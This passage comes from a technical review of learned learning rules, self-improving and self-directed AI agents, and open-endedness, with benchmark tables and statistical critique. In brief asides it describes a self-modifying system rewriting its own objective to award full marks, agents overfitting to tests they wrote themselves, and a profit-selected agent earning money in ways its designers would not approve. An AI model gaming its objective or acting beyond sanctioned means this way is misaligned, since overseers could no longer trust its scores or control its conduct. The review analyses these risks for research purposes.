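| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. Although Breakout was among the games used to discover Disco103, the rule did barely better there than an untrained one. These results suggest that how well a learned rule works can depend heavily on the kind of agent that uses it. They don't contradict the *Nature* results, because the agents, their inputs and the length of training all differed.

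GREMLIN was trained on 16 games whose physics and rewards were random neural networks. It beat the untrained rule on all 26 games in the study, including the six human-designed games above. Training in random environments can therefore improve a rule, and a computer can generate as many of them as needed. But DQN, a rule designed by people, still did better on 25 of the 26 games. A version of DQN also helped determine the training games, because Gaspard kept only those on which it could learn more than a simple pattern of actions.

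*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examines how the Disco103 rule works. The rule has a memory that persists from one update to the next, which seems to help it adjust to the size of the rewards. In a simple catching game, agents did well when Luo multiplied every reward by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after each update, they did well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

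Disco103 also adapted faster than DQN when Luo reversed the game's controls, but this was because the two methods stored different amounts of past experience, not because of the learned rule. The advantage disappeared once both stored the same amount. In a test of exploration, where the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct moves, Disco103 reliably solved sequences of up to 12 moves, the same as DQN.

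The environments used for discovery had one learner each. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) paired Disco103 agents with partners that were also learning. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The partner had learned to compensate for an agent that had become slightly worse.

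With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard method designed by people, both with its usual partner and with unfamiliar ones. In a cooking game, Disco103 agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for MAPPO. The rule can therefore work well in a setting that wasn't used to discover it, but a team's score may not show what each agent has learned.

### Rules written as code

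A language model can write a learning rule as a short program, which people can read more easily than the weights of a meta-network. In an early example, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write loss functions for training language models on pairs of answers, one of which a person had preferred. The system trained a model with each function, scored the model on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, and showed GPT-4 the score before it wrote the next function.

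After about 100 attempts, the researchers singled out a function they called DiscoPOP:

loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w × e^(−βρ), where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/0.05))

Here ρ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other one, and people choose the value of β. The first part is the standard loss, and w gradually replaces it with the second part as ρ rises.

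The MT-Bench score poorly predicted which function would do best on other benchmarks. The function that won on MT-Bench scored 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.89 for the standard loss, but did slightly worse than the standard loss on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP scored only 7.92 on MT-Bench but raised the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 11.2 to 13.2 percent. Each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. The researchers chose DiscoPOP partly because it did well on additional tests like AlpacaEval, so these results may be a little optimistic.

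DiscoPOP was discovered with β fixed at 0.05, and it failed at some other values. In a later experiment on writing positive film reviews, training did not converge reliably when β was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews.

The formula may explain why the value of β matters so much. When β is 0.05, w rises from 0.5 to 0.88 as ρ goes from 0 to 2. When β is 2.5, w rises by the same amount as ρ goes from 0 to only 0.04, so a very small change in ρ switches the loss from one form to the other.

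Later searches have rewritten larger parts of learning algorithms. Goldie and colleagues compared several approaches and found that language models can discover good algorithms in few trials, provided they start from a good existing one. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to get further from existing ideas by forbidding bootstrapping and other standard techniques during the search. After tuning, the resulting rules were competitive with standard algorithms. The researchers still judged every rule in the search by its average score on the same five tasks.

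*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar search to games with several players. The search scores each algorithm by how little an opponent could exploit the strategies that algorithm learns.

### Which programs transfer?

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved parts of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms and improved the average return in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The size of the gain depended heavily on the starting program. On nine movement tasks, the median gain was 20.1 percent when the search started from the researchers' own basic version of the SAC algorithm, but only 2.6 percent when it started from strong public versions.

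For SAC, the best programs for 16 of 17 tasks replaced squared error with a loss that is less sensitive to large mistakes. A mistake of 10 counts 100 times as much as a mistake of 1 under squared error, but only 19 times as much under the Huber loss, one of the replacements, if that loss becomes linear at 1. Such losses are well known, so this was mostly a rediscovery, though Li and colleagues believe another common change was new for SAC.

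They also tested four of the evolved programs, each on eight movement tasks it had not evolved on. Three programs beat the starting algorithm on six or seven of the eight tasks, but the fourth did so on only two. The fourth changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps. One of the successful programs used the fraction of training completed instead, so its schedule adjusted when the length of training changed.

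### Agents that design optimizers

An optimizer searches for the best solution to a problem, such as the shortest safe path for a drone. A learned optimizer contains a trained component that adjusts the search as it runs. *Learning to Optimize* (2016) describes an early one that was faster than hand-designed algorithms or found better solutions.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, apply the approach of Hyperagents to learned optimizers. A task agent edits the optimizer's code, including its neural network, its search method and its training procedure. A hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and its own. The system scores each optimizer by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

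score = (starting value − final value) / (starting value − best possible value)

A search that starts at 100 and ends at 10 scores 0.9 if the best possible value is 0. Calculating this score requires knowing that best value, which people know for many artificial test problems but rarely for real ones.

The largest late gain raised the score from 0.918 to 0.971. It came after the hyper agent had instructed itself to check systematically whether its designs were really new, and had then instructed the task agent to combine different search methods and give the network information about its progress.

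In the final test, the best optimizer found by the search averaged 0.967, compared with 0.894 for the best existing one. Yu and colleagues call this a 121.7 percent improvement, but they measure both optimizers' gains from 0.834, the score of the weakest method they compared. The optimizer's network had not trained on the test problems, but the search had used scores on those problems to choose between versions, so the final score may be inflated.

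Yu and colleagues also tried the optimizer in four settings outside its training range, including drone path planning, and report little sign of overfitting. For problems with constraints or several competing goals, they ran the evolution again from the best optimizer, and some of the new versions outperformed specialist algorithms. This is evidence that the design is a useful starting point for a search in a new field, but not that one optimizer works everywhere.

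### Networks that change their own weights

An outer loop is also a learning method that somebody has to design. A third loop could improve it, but somebody would have to design that loop too, and so on without end. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) tries to avoid this with a self-referential network, which can change all its own weights, including those that determine how it makes later changes.

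A network has far more weights than outputs, so to change its weights it has to use each output many times. It outputs two lists of numbers and multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. Two lists of 100 numbers are enough to change 10,000 weights.

The method starts with a random network and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a stored version of the network, favouring those with a higher average reward.
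2. Run it in the environment while it changes its own weights.
3. Store the changed version.

In one test, the network had to choose between two levers, only one of which gave a reward. It learned to pick the right one after about 40 rounds, no faster than a search that changed the weights at random. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than the random search. This suggests that the method had selected networks that were better at changing themselves. But the network kept the pole up for only about 100 steps, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe their experiments as minimal.

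No outside procedure changes the weights in this method, but average reward still determines which versions run most often. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether this selection rule is itself a simple outer optimizer, but either way, people chose the reward it uses.

### The outer objective

| System | What it learned | What people chose as the outer objective |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoRL | Update rule, including what to predict | Return in 57 or 103 environments |
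| Hyperagents, on the robot task | Inner reward | How well the trained robot performed |
| DiscoPOP | Loss function | MT-Bench score |
| RLDiscover | Parts of reinforcement learning algorithms | Average return on a chosen task |
| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | An optimizer and instructions for improving it | Share of the possible improvement on chosen problems |
| Self-referential network | Its own weights | Average reward |

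Machines have learned both update rules and inner rewards, and some of these work well on tasks that were not used to discover them. However, none of the systems in the table learned its outer objective.

If an outer loop could change R as well as m and kept any change that raised the score, the easiest improvement would be a new R that gives every agent full marks. To prevent this, the system needs a separate test for comparing versions of R, such as the human labels that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses to check new evaluators. That test then becomes the outer objective. R could also change without any test, for example at random, but the system would then have no basis for calling the new objective better.

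## What do agents do when no benchmark is given?

People chose the outer objective for every system that learned its own reward or learning rule. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers instead hid the tests from the agents. In some, they asked an agent to improve itself without telling it how they would measure the improvement, and in others they gave it no task.

An agent may be able to work towards a given goal without seeing any scores, to choose its own goal, or to keep finding new goals after the first. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

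### Self-improvement without scores

In *RSI-Env*, an agent starts with the model Qwen3.8-27B and a minimal scaffold with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for summarizing its own history. It gets ten rounds of up to three hours each. In each round it can edit the scaffold, train the model, or do both. It keeps its notes and experiments from earlier rounds. Each accepted version carries out the next round.

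A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, accepts any new version that is valid and runs. It also measures the agent on four benchmarks, but those scores don't affect acceptance. This acceptance rule is a minimal criterion, like the one for entering the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

The researchers tested the agent with three kinds of goals. Under the open goal, the agent has to improve its capabilities without losing existing ones, choose the direction of improvement and gather its own evidence of progress. Under a capability goal, it is given a broad area to improve in, which can be reasoning, knowledge or tool use. Under the third, it is given a specific benchmark and can request its scores. For comparison, the researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra improve the same starting agent without changing themselves.

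The table shows the results under the open goal, in percent. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, AIME 2026 has 30 competition maths problems, and the researchers used 500 of SimpleQA's short factual questions. A Terminal-Bench task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Who made the changes | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SimpleQA | Hours used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
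| Nobody (starting agent) | 65.2 | 53.3 | 12.4 | 82.0 | – |
| The agent itself | 73.2 | 56.7 | 9.0 | 77.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.6 | 36.7 | 9.0 | 81.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.7 | 60.0 | 11.2 | 79.8 | 7.0 |

The agent's own changes made it better at science questions but worse at factual ones. Only one new version was accepted, an edit to the scaffold. The agent kept testing itself and analysing its failures, but no later version replaced that one.

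Sol made ten changes in a little over an hour and left the agent worse on all four benchmarks. The procedure could not prevent this because it accepts any new version that runs. Stronger models were not consistently better at improving agents in the other settings either, but the comparison partly reflects differences in effort. Without benchmark feedback, Sol never used more than 1.3 of its 30 hours, and none of the final versions from Sol or Astra had retrained weights.

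### What the numbers can bear

According to *RSI-Env*, the AIME score is an average over three attempts at each problem, so the rise from 53.3 to 56.7 percent means 51 correct answers out of 90 instead of 48.

The scores may be based on fewer than three attempts per question. All 13 AIME scores in the main comparison are exact multiples of 1/30, while averages over three attempts would often fall between those multiples. Similarly, the GPQA Diamond scores are multiples of 1/198, and the SimpleQA scores are multiples of 1/500. If each score reflects one answer per question, the agent solved 17 AIME problems instead of 16.

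On that reading, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the standard errors of the differences are as follows:

| Benchmark | Change under the open goal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | +3.3 points | 13 points |
| GPQA Diamond | +8.0 points | 4.6 points |
| SimpleQA | −4.8 points | 2.5 points |

The true errors are probably somewhat smaller, because both versions of the agent answered the same questions. The AIME gain is still far too small to distinguish from chance. The GPQA Diamond gain may well be real, but the evidence for the SimpleQA loss is at least as strong.

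These errors also don't include chance variation between searches, because *RSI-Env* reports one run for each combination of goal and improver. A second run under the open goal might have taken a different direction.

Each improver has 16 scores across the open goal and the three capability goals. The agent's own changes raised eight, lowered seven and left one the same. Astra raised six and lowered eight, and Sol raised four and lowered ten. So an agent can change what it is good at without seeing any scores, but there is little sign that it improved overall.

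### Does it help to name the target?

The next table compares the self-improving agent's scores under increasingly precise goals. The capability goal in each row is the one that matches the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Open goal | Capability goal | Named benchmark with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 18.0 |
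| SimpleQA | 82.0 | 77.2 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

On Terminal-Bench, the agent did better the more precisely people described the target, though the scores of 12.4 and 18.0 percent represent only 11 and 16 tasks out of 89. On SimpleQA, it did worst when it knew the benchmark and could ask for its score, and the 16.4-point drop is much too large to be chance. Feedback evidently does not guarantee improvement if the agent can keep a version that scores worse.

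The knowledge goal led to the best-supported gain. An edit to the scaffold raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0 to 85.0 percent. The edited agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88.0 percent. Either gain alone could be luck, but the combined gain of 30 more correct answers probably isn't. The same agent's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 65.2 to 53.0 percent.

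The agent had instructions to preserve its other abilities, but without access to the tests, it could notice only the losses that its own checks happened to cover.

### Learning from the work of editing

Agents that rewrite themselves produce a record of that work, including failed edits and tools that hindered it. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) used these records in place of benchmark scores. They reasoned that editing an agent requires reading unfamiliar code, diagnosing failures and checking changes, skills that also help with ordinary programming.

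The search starts from an agent based on the Darwin Gödel Machine's and develops two lines of descendants. In each of ten generations, the latest agent in each line does the following:

1. It reads the records of both lines' previous editing sessions.
2. It decides which limitation matters most.
3. It edits and tests a copy of its own code, which becomes the next agent in its line.

The agents in one line are told to build new capabilities, and those in the other are told to get better at changing their approach when something fails. The models' weights stay frozen. The agents see no benchmark tasks, and Yang and colleagues tested the last agent in each line only after the search ended.

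They ran the search once with OpenAI models and once with DeepSeek models. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Models and benchmark | Starting agent | Capability line | Adaptive line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 53.3 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 81.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
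| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Multilingual | 68.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek V4, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 71.9 |

Ten of the twelve results are better than the starting agent's, one is the same and one is worse. Most of the individual differences could be due to chance, since the benchmarks had only 60 to 120 tasks, but their direction is fairly consistent. These results are better evidence than *RSI-Env* provides that an agent can improve without scores, but they come from only two searches, and the two lines in each search shared their records.

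The agents' changes also make the gains plausible. A basic agent soon runs into the same problems when editing its own code as when editing a project like Django. The agents added tools for viewing selected lines, replacing an exact piece of text and searching files, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it was guided by SWE-bench scores. The final agents used exact replacement on more than 70 percent of the benchmark tasks.

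The records let one line of agents fix the other's mistakes. In the DeepSeek search, an agent in one line shortened long search results by keeping only the beginning and end of each line of text, which could cut out the match. An agent in the other line read the record and centred each excerpt on the match. The first line then reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

Yang and colleagues also ran two controls on SWE-bench Verified. The scores are averages over both lines.

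| Version | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| No access to earlier records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full method | 76.2 | 86.7 |

The full method did best in both cases, but it beat the controls by at most 3.5 tasks out of 120. These results are some evidence that records and a changing improver help, but they are not conclusive.

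Two searches guided by benchmark scores did about as well as SelfSearch but cost more. With the OpenAI models, they cost $7.53 to $12.35, compared with $6.52 for SelfSearch. Those searches scored each agent on only ten tasks, so a single task changed the score by ten points. The comparison shows that such a crude score adds little, but it doesn't test how much a better score would help.

### What still guides the search

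In SelfSearch, each agent has one successor, which takes over if it passes a basic technical check, so the search does not select among agents. Selection happens earlier, when the model decides which limitation to fix and which of its edits to keep.

People influence what the agents do through the instructions. Yang and colleagues wrote the two search directions, told the agents to keep changes broadly useful, and refined the goals after reading the code from trial searches. They did not use benchmark results to refine the goals, but they could see whether the agents were building sensible things.

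The wording of the goal may have mattered a good deal. The OpenAI agents' goal was a "greater ability to improve agents, including itself", and from the eighth generation on, both of their lines worked almost entirely on a tool for reading records of earlier editing sessions. The final agents never used that tool on a benchmark task.

The DeepSeek agents had the goal of "greater expected task-solving capability", plus advice to prioritize ordinary tasks. Their last changes prevented file-editing errors, such as the loss of tabs and line endings. The two searches used different models as well as different goals, so the wording is only a likely explanation for the difference. In both searches, though, the later changes mostly refined tools the agents already had.

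### When the goal is vague

SelfSearch tested its agents on programming, the skill they practised while editing themselves. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem by giving agents only a capability goal in ordinary language. The agents must interpret the goal, find or write training data, choose between training the model and editing the scaffold, and decide whether they have improved. Experts wrote 520 hidden test items for six such goals.

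The agents routinely trained models and edited scaffolds, but improvements from training were rare and unstable. The best scaffold an agent produced scored below Qwen-Agent, a scaffold built by people. The agents also spent more of their effort interpreting the goal than they did when given explicit targets.

The agents often trained on data that did not match the goal, then relied on their own tests, which were too narrow. Higher scores on those tests did not carry over to the hidden items, and further training sometimes erased earlier gains. An agent without a benchmark can therefore still overfit to a proxy, the tests it writes itself.

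*RSI-Env* reports a gain on at least one matching benchmark for every capability goal, which seems more encouraging, although the gain for work with tools was two tasks. Its instructions were also less vague than those of Wu and colleagues, who left more of the interpretation to the agent. For the knowledge goal, for example, the agent was told to keep track of units, notice conflicting evidence and judge its own confidence.

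### Agents that choose what to do

The agents in all three experiments knew that they were supposed to improve. Other researchers have removed even that instruction.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files and let it set its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that check for square numbers. These are standard beginner exercises, and the researchers attribute the choice to the model's training data. The agent solved its tasks well but sometimes repeated one because it had not recorded finishing it. When a person asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run but then lost the advice because it had not saved it.

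Larger models choose more ambitious projects. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six models from four companies that they could do what they wanted, and ran each three times for ten cycles. GPT-5 and o3 started a project every time. In one run, o3 studied how ants find routes, proposed an algorithm in which the ants also mark bad paths, and wrote a simulation of it. It couldn't run the code, so it looked for bugs by reasoning through each step.

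Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophical questions about its own nature. Grok 4 did something different each time.

GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 each kept to one kind of activity, which suggests that training can largely determine what a model does when left to choose its own activity. The other three models varied between runs. But Szeider used settings that make a model's output less random, which would also tend to make repeated runs from the same prompt alike. The prompt also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and existing in cycles, which may have encouraged some of them to write about themselves.

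The longest of these experiments, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), lasted about twelve weeks. It gave six agents long-term memory, internet access and a budget that covered their running costs. People set up accounts and repaired failures but assigned no work. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, another made animations from text characters, and a third wrote essays and a small game.

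At first, the agents mostly responded to messages. The software they ran on described them as assistants with no goals of their own. After Masumori and colleagues replaced this description with one of the agents as artificial life, unprompted messages increased steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate spontaneous behaviour from the effect of the new description. Their measure is also generous, because it counts any message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, even though a timer regularly woke the agents.

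The agents had some freedom over their activities, but the researchers had given them the goal of survival. None earned enough to keep running before the initial $600 ran out, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5.

Some of this failure happened because websites often block automated users. But Masumori and colleagues also conclude that models are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve than at solving assigned ones.

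### Finding the next goal

Agents that explore for a long time tend to narrow their search. *APEX* (2026) describes agents that learn from experience and improve early, then stop finding different strategies. This is hard to notice because their average scores can stay high. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports similar behavior in an agent that proposed its own changes to neural networks and tested each one. The agent reached plateaus, stayed close to whatever had worked recently and avoided risks after a bold idea failed.

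Training on assigned tasks may be part of the cause. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how many of an environment's important places, objects and states an agent discovers when it has no task. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 percent of them on average, but only 18.8 percent after reinforcement learning on tasks. Nachkov and colleagues conclude from their own agent's failings that training models to set goals could help, since models have never been trained to do so.

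For now, designers often add variety with explicit rules. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that gives itself exploration tasks when idle. A language model rates the tasks from 1 to 10 for usefulness and innovation, and each list must cover at least four categories of skill. The ratings serve as an interestingness model, and the category rule keeps the agent from spending all its time on one kind of task.

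Even twelve weeks of activity is not evidence that an agent keeps finding new goals. In *OpenLife*, the agents' self-directed output became easier to tell apart until mid-May, after which the differences levelled off. This measures how much the agents differed from one another, not whether each was still doing anything new, since an agent that composed a thousand similar pieces of music would still be easy to recognize.

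## Does open-endedness only move the fixed objective elsewhere?

Even when agents run without a benchmark, people write their instructions and decide how to accept new versions. This invites a general objection to open-endedness:

1. Every search builds on some candidates rather than others, by some rule.
2. People wrote that rule or trained the model that applies it.
3. The rule is the search's objective.
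4. So people fixed the objective, and open-endedness has only moved it.

Several authors make parts of this argument. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) says that algorithms that avoid measuring fitness, such as a version of novelty search, "still have an extrinsic evaluation function at their core", meaning one that a programmer imposed from outside. A program for changing the function wouldn't help much, because it could make only the kinds of change its programmer had allowed. The blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* says that current agents can edit their prompts, tools and code but "can't redefine success". In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that adding a system to improve the improver "merely shifts the issue upward".

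If an objective is whatever a search uses to choose candidates, then a novelty score is an objective and the third premise is true by definition. The second premise is roughly true of the systems built so far. A language model's judgments about candidates come from text that nobody wrote for this purpose, but people still chose the model and its prompt. The argument is weakest in its use of "fixed", which can mean several things.

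### Four things that can stay fixed

- A target state is a result that would complete the search, such as solving every task in a benchmark.
- A selection rule decides which candidates the search keeps or builds on.
- A domain is the range of things the search could ever produce.
- An observer judges what is new and worth learning from.

The table shows what people fixed in seven systems, with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) for comparison.

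| System | Target state | Selection rule | Domain | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Every benchmark task solved | Fixed | Scaffold code around frozen models | None |
| Novelty search | None | Fixed | What one robot can do in one world | Fixed measure of difference, growing archive |
| POET | None overall, one per terrain | Fixed | Obstacle courses for one kind of walker | Fixed measure of difference, growing archive |
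| OMNI-EPIC | None overall, one per task | Fixed | Tasks in code for one simulated robot | Chosen language model, growing archive |
| Absolute Zero | None | Fixed | Three kinds of task about Python programs | The solver, which changes |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine, writing papers | None | Evaluator changes, but not the rule for replacing it | Scientific papers and the code that writes them | Reviewer changes, but not the human labels that check it |
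| DiscoRL | None | Fixed | Learning rules that one kind of network can express | None |
| RSI-Env, open goal | None | Fixed | Scaffold code and model weights | The agent, which changes |

The objection is correct that selection rules remain fixed. Even in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, people fixed the rule for replacing evaluators. But only the DGM has an overall target state. Its search would be complete if an agent solved every benchmark task, while a search for novelty has no such endpoint. Lehman and Stanley checked whether a robot had reached the maze's goal only to know when to stop their novelty search.

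The domain seems to matter more than the rule when a search stalls. POET most likely stopped producing new challenges because of how it encoded terrains. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off anyway once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

### A constant rule with changing demands

Lehman and Stanley reply that novelty search compares each candidate with earlier ones and sets no goal. Suppose a robot's novelty is its average distance from the three nearest points where earlier robots stopped. If earlier robots stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, a new one that stops at 10 metres has a novelty of 9. If the next robots stop at 9 and 11 metres, another robot that stops at 10 metres has a novelty of only 0.67. A score based on the distance to a goal would rate both 10-metre robots the same.

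New behaviour also tends to get harder to find. Once the search has found a few ways for a walking robot to fall over, the robot has to stay upright to do anything new. The search also tends to find simple behaviours before complex ones, because the robots' neural networks start small and grow.

People still choose which differences count as novel, so they control the kind of novelty a search selects for, but not where the search ends up.

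In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley compare this with natural evolution, which has no final objective. Taylor's description of selection shows how the demands on organisms can change although evolution always favours those that leave more offspring:

reproductive success = E(p, a, b)

Here p is an organism's body and behaviour, a is its non-living surroundings, and b is the other organisms around it. The function E can stay constant while its result changes. A thick shell protects a snail until a predator evolves that can crack it, which is a change in b. An organism can also change a, as a beaver does when it builds a dam.

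Taylor argues that organisms may escape a dead end by evolving better ways of producing varied offspring. But if the criteria for success never change, evolution still stops once all the organisms have reached the best possible result. The same should apply to Hyperagents, whose agents can improve how they produce new versions but cannot change their tasks or evaluator.

The objection also suggests that a system would be more open-ended if nobody wrote its selection rule. Artificial worlds such as Tierra test this idea. Tierra's programs copy themselves and compete for space in a computer's memory. There is no score, and a program succeeds by being copied. Parasites evolved, followed by programs that could resist them. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds all struggled to keep producing anything new. Removing the score was therefore not enough to keep new things appearing.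 One plausible reason is Tierra's environment, which Taylor calls "very impoverished".

### Running out of new things

The simplest limit on a search is the number of different things it can find. If a measure of behaviour distinguishes 100 places where a robot can stop, novelty search has nothing new to find once it has reached all 100. If novelty is the distance to the nearest earlier behaviour, every later robot scores zero. The average distance to several neighbours could still be positive, but it would only rank old behaviours against one another.

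If each trial ended in a random place, finding all 100 would take an average of

100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 trials

The last place alone would take 100 trials. Lehman and Stanley see a limited number of behaviours as an advantage, because it keeps novelty search from wandering endlessly. But it also means the search eventually runs out of new behaviours.

A more detailed description postpones that point. If the description records which of the 100 places the robot occupies at each of ten moments, there are 100¹⁰ possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years, although walls and the robot's speed would rule most of them out. Taylor accepts that a finite space can be open-ended in practice if no search could ever exhaust it. But most of the robot's possible paths would differ only trivially from one another.

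A similar limit applies to any closed deterministic system, meaning one that receives nothing from outside and whose present state fully determines its next one. A system that stores n bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps. It then repeats whatever followed that state the first time. For example, a three-bit system must start repeating within eight steps.

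In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) studied how part of a larger system can go longer without repeating than a closed system of the same size could. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A closed row of w cells with a fixed rule must repeat an earlier state within 2ʷ steps.

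One row served as an "organism" whose rule could change, usually under the influence of a second row, its environment. Adams and colleagues define two properties:

- Unbounded evolution means that the organism's sequence of states or rules goes on for longer than 2ʷ steps without repeating.
- Innovation means that no isolated row of the same width with a fixed rule could produce the organism's sequence of states.

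They count an organism as open-ended if it has both. The table shows the percentage of sampled runs that qualified.

| What changes the organism's rule | 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (isolated row) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance | 7.42 | 2.76 | 0.0005 |
| The environment alone | 42.47 | 10.43 | 0.70 |
| The organism and an environment of equal width | 0.02 | 3.41 | 1.06 |
| The organism and an environment 2.5 times as wide | 28.14 | 8.64 | 5.34 |

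The most successful seven-cell organisms had rules that depended on both their own state and a large environment. Adams and colleagues conclude that only part of a system can be open-ended, and only if that part interacts with something outside it.

The word "unbounded" is a little misleading because the organism and its environment together still form a closed system, so the environment can only delay repetition. For example, an organism of four cells, an environment of ten, and eight bits for the organism's changeable rule make 22 bits in all. The organism alone would repeat within 16 steps, and the whole system must repeat within 2²², or about 4.2 million.

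Repetition is also a poor measure of creativity, which depends on whether new states include anything worth finding. A counter that steps through every 300-bit number takes 2³⁰⁰ steps to repeat, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but watching it would teach us nothing. A self-rewriting agent uses far more than 300 bits of memory, so the limit on how long it can run without repeating has no practical effect.

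### Discoveries that open new spaces

Taylor distinguishes three kinds of novelty by how much an observer has to change their description of the system. Simulated creatures provide an example of each:

- Exploratory novelty fits the existing description, such as a creature with longer legs than any before it.
- Expansive novelty requires a new description but no new concepts, such as walking on legs in a world where creatures have only slithered.
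- Transformational novelty requires a new concept, such as flight where all movement has been on the ground.

The second and third kinds depend on stepping stones, which are discoveries that make a whole set of new forms possible. The first animal with a segmented body may have been unremarkable, but segments later allowed new ways of moving.

Variation and selection can keep a population exploring the space it already has, but Taylor finds that they don't explain where new space comes from. In nature, the laws of physics and chemistry already contained that new space. Living things reach it partly because their components have several properties at once, so a structure that evolved for one purpose may be useful for another.

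They also reach it by combining parts. Connecting batteries in series only raises the voltage, while combining subroutines can produce a program that does something none of them could do alone. Most artificial worlds have few components with more than one use, which helps explain why these worlds stall.

Agents that write code are much better placed. Code is one of Taylor's examples of parts that combine into new functions, and Zhang and colleagues note that an agent able to edit any Python code could in principle build any computable machine. In practice, the frozen model limits which edits the agent is likely to try, and the budget limits how many it can test.

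A fixed benchmark also limits self-improvement because it doesn't measure gains outside its tasks. A tool for reading scientific papers and extracting their data could let an agent do a large new area of work, but it wouldn't raise the agent's score on 60 programming exercises.

Access to the outside world could help. Taylor suggests letting evolving programs use the internet, for example as trading agents that discover new sources of data. Hughes and colleagues describe the internet as a rich and growing supply of tasks that matter to people. In terms of the cellular automata, the agent would be a small organism in an enormous environment.

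But the outside world has to affect which agents succeed. An agent that could browse the web but was still scored on the same 60 exercises would have new material but face the same demands. A trading agent's profit, by contrast, depends on what other traders do, so an approach that worked last year may fail today. The selection rule stays constant, as in natural selection, while the demands change without anyone writing a new benchmark. However, an agent selected only for profit might also make money in ways its designers would never approve of.

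### Can a system be its own observer?

If people cannot judge everything a system produces, the system might judge its own work. Hughes and colleagues allow for this in their definition. They call an observer inside the system a proxy observer if its judgements help to improve the system. AlphaGo is one of their examples, because it played against itself and learned from moves it had not predicted.

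An observer with a limited memory can mistake repetition for novelty. Suppose an agent composes music and compares each piece with the last ten. If it cycles through eleven different melodies, every piece will count as new. A listener who remembers the last eleven pieces will notice the repetition as soon as the cycle restarts.

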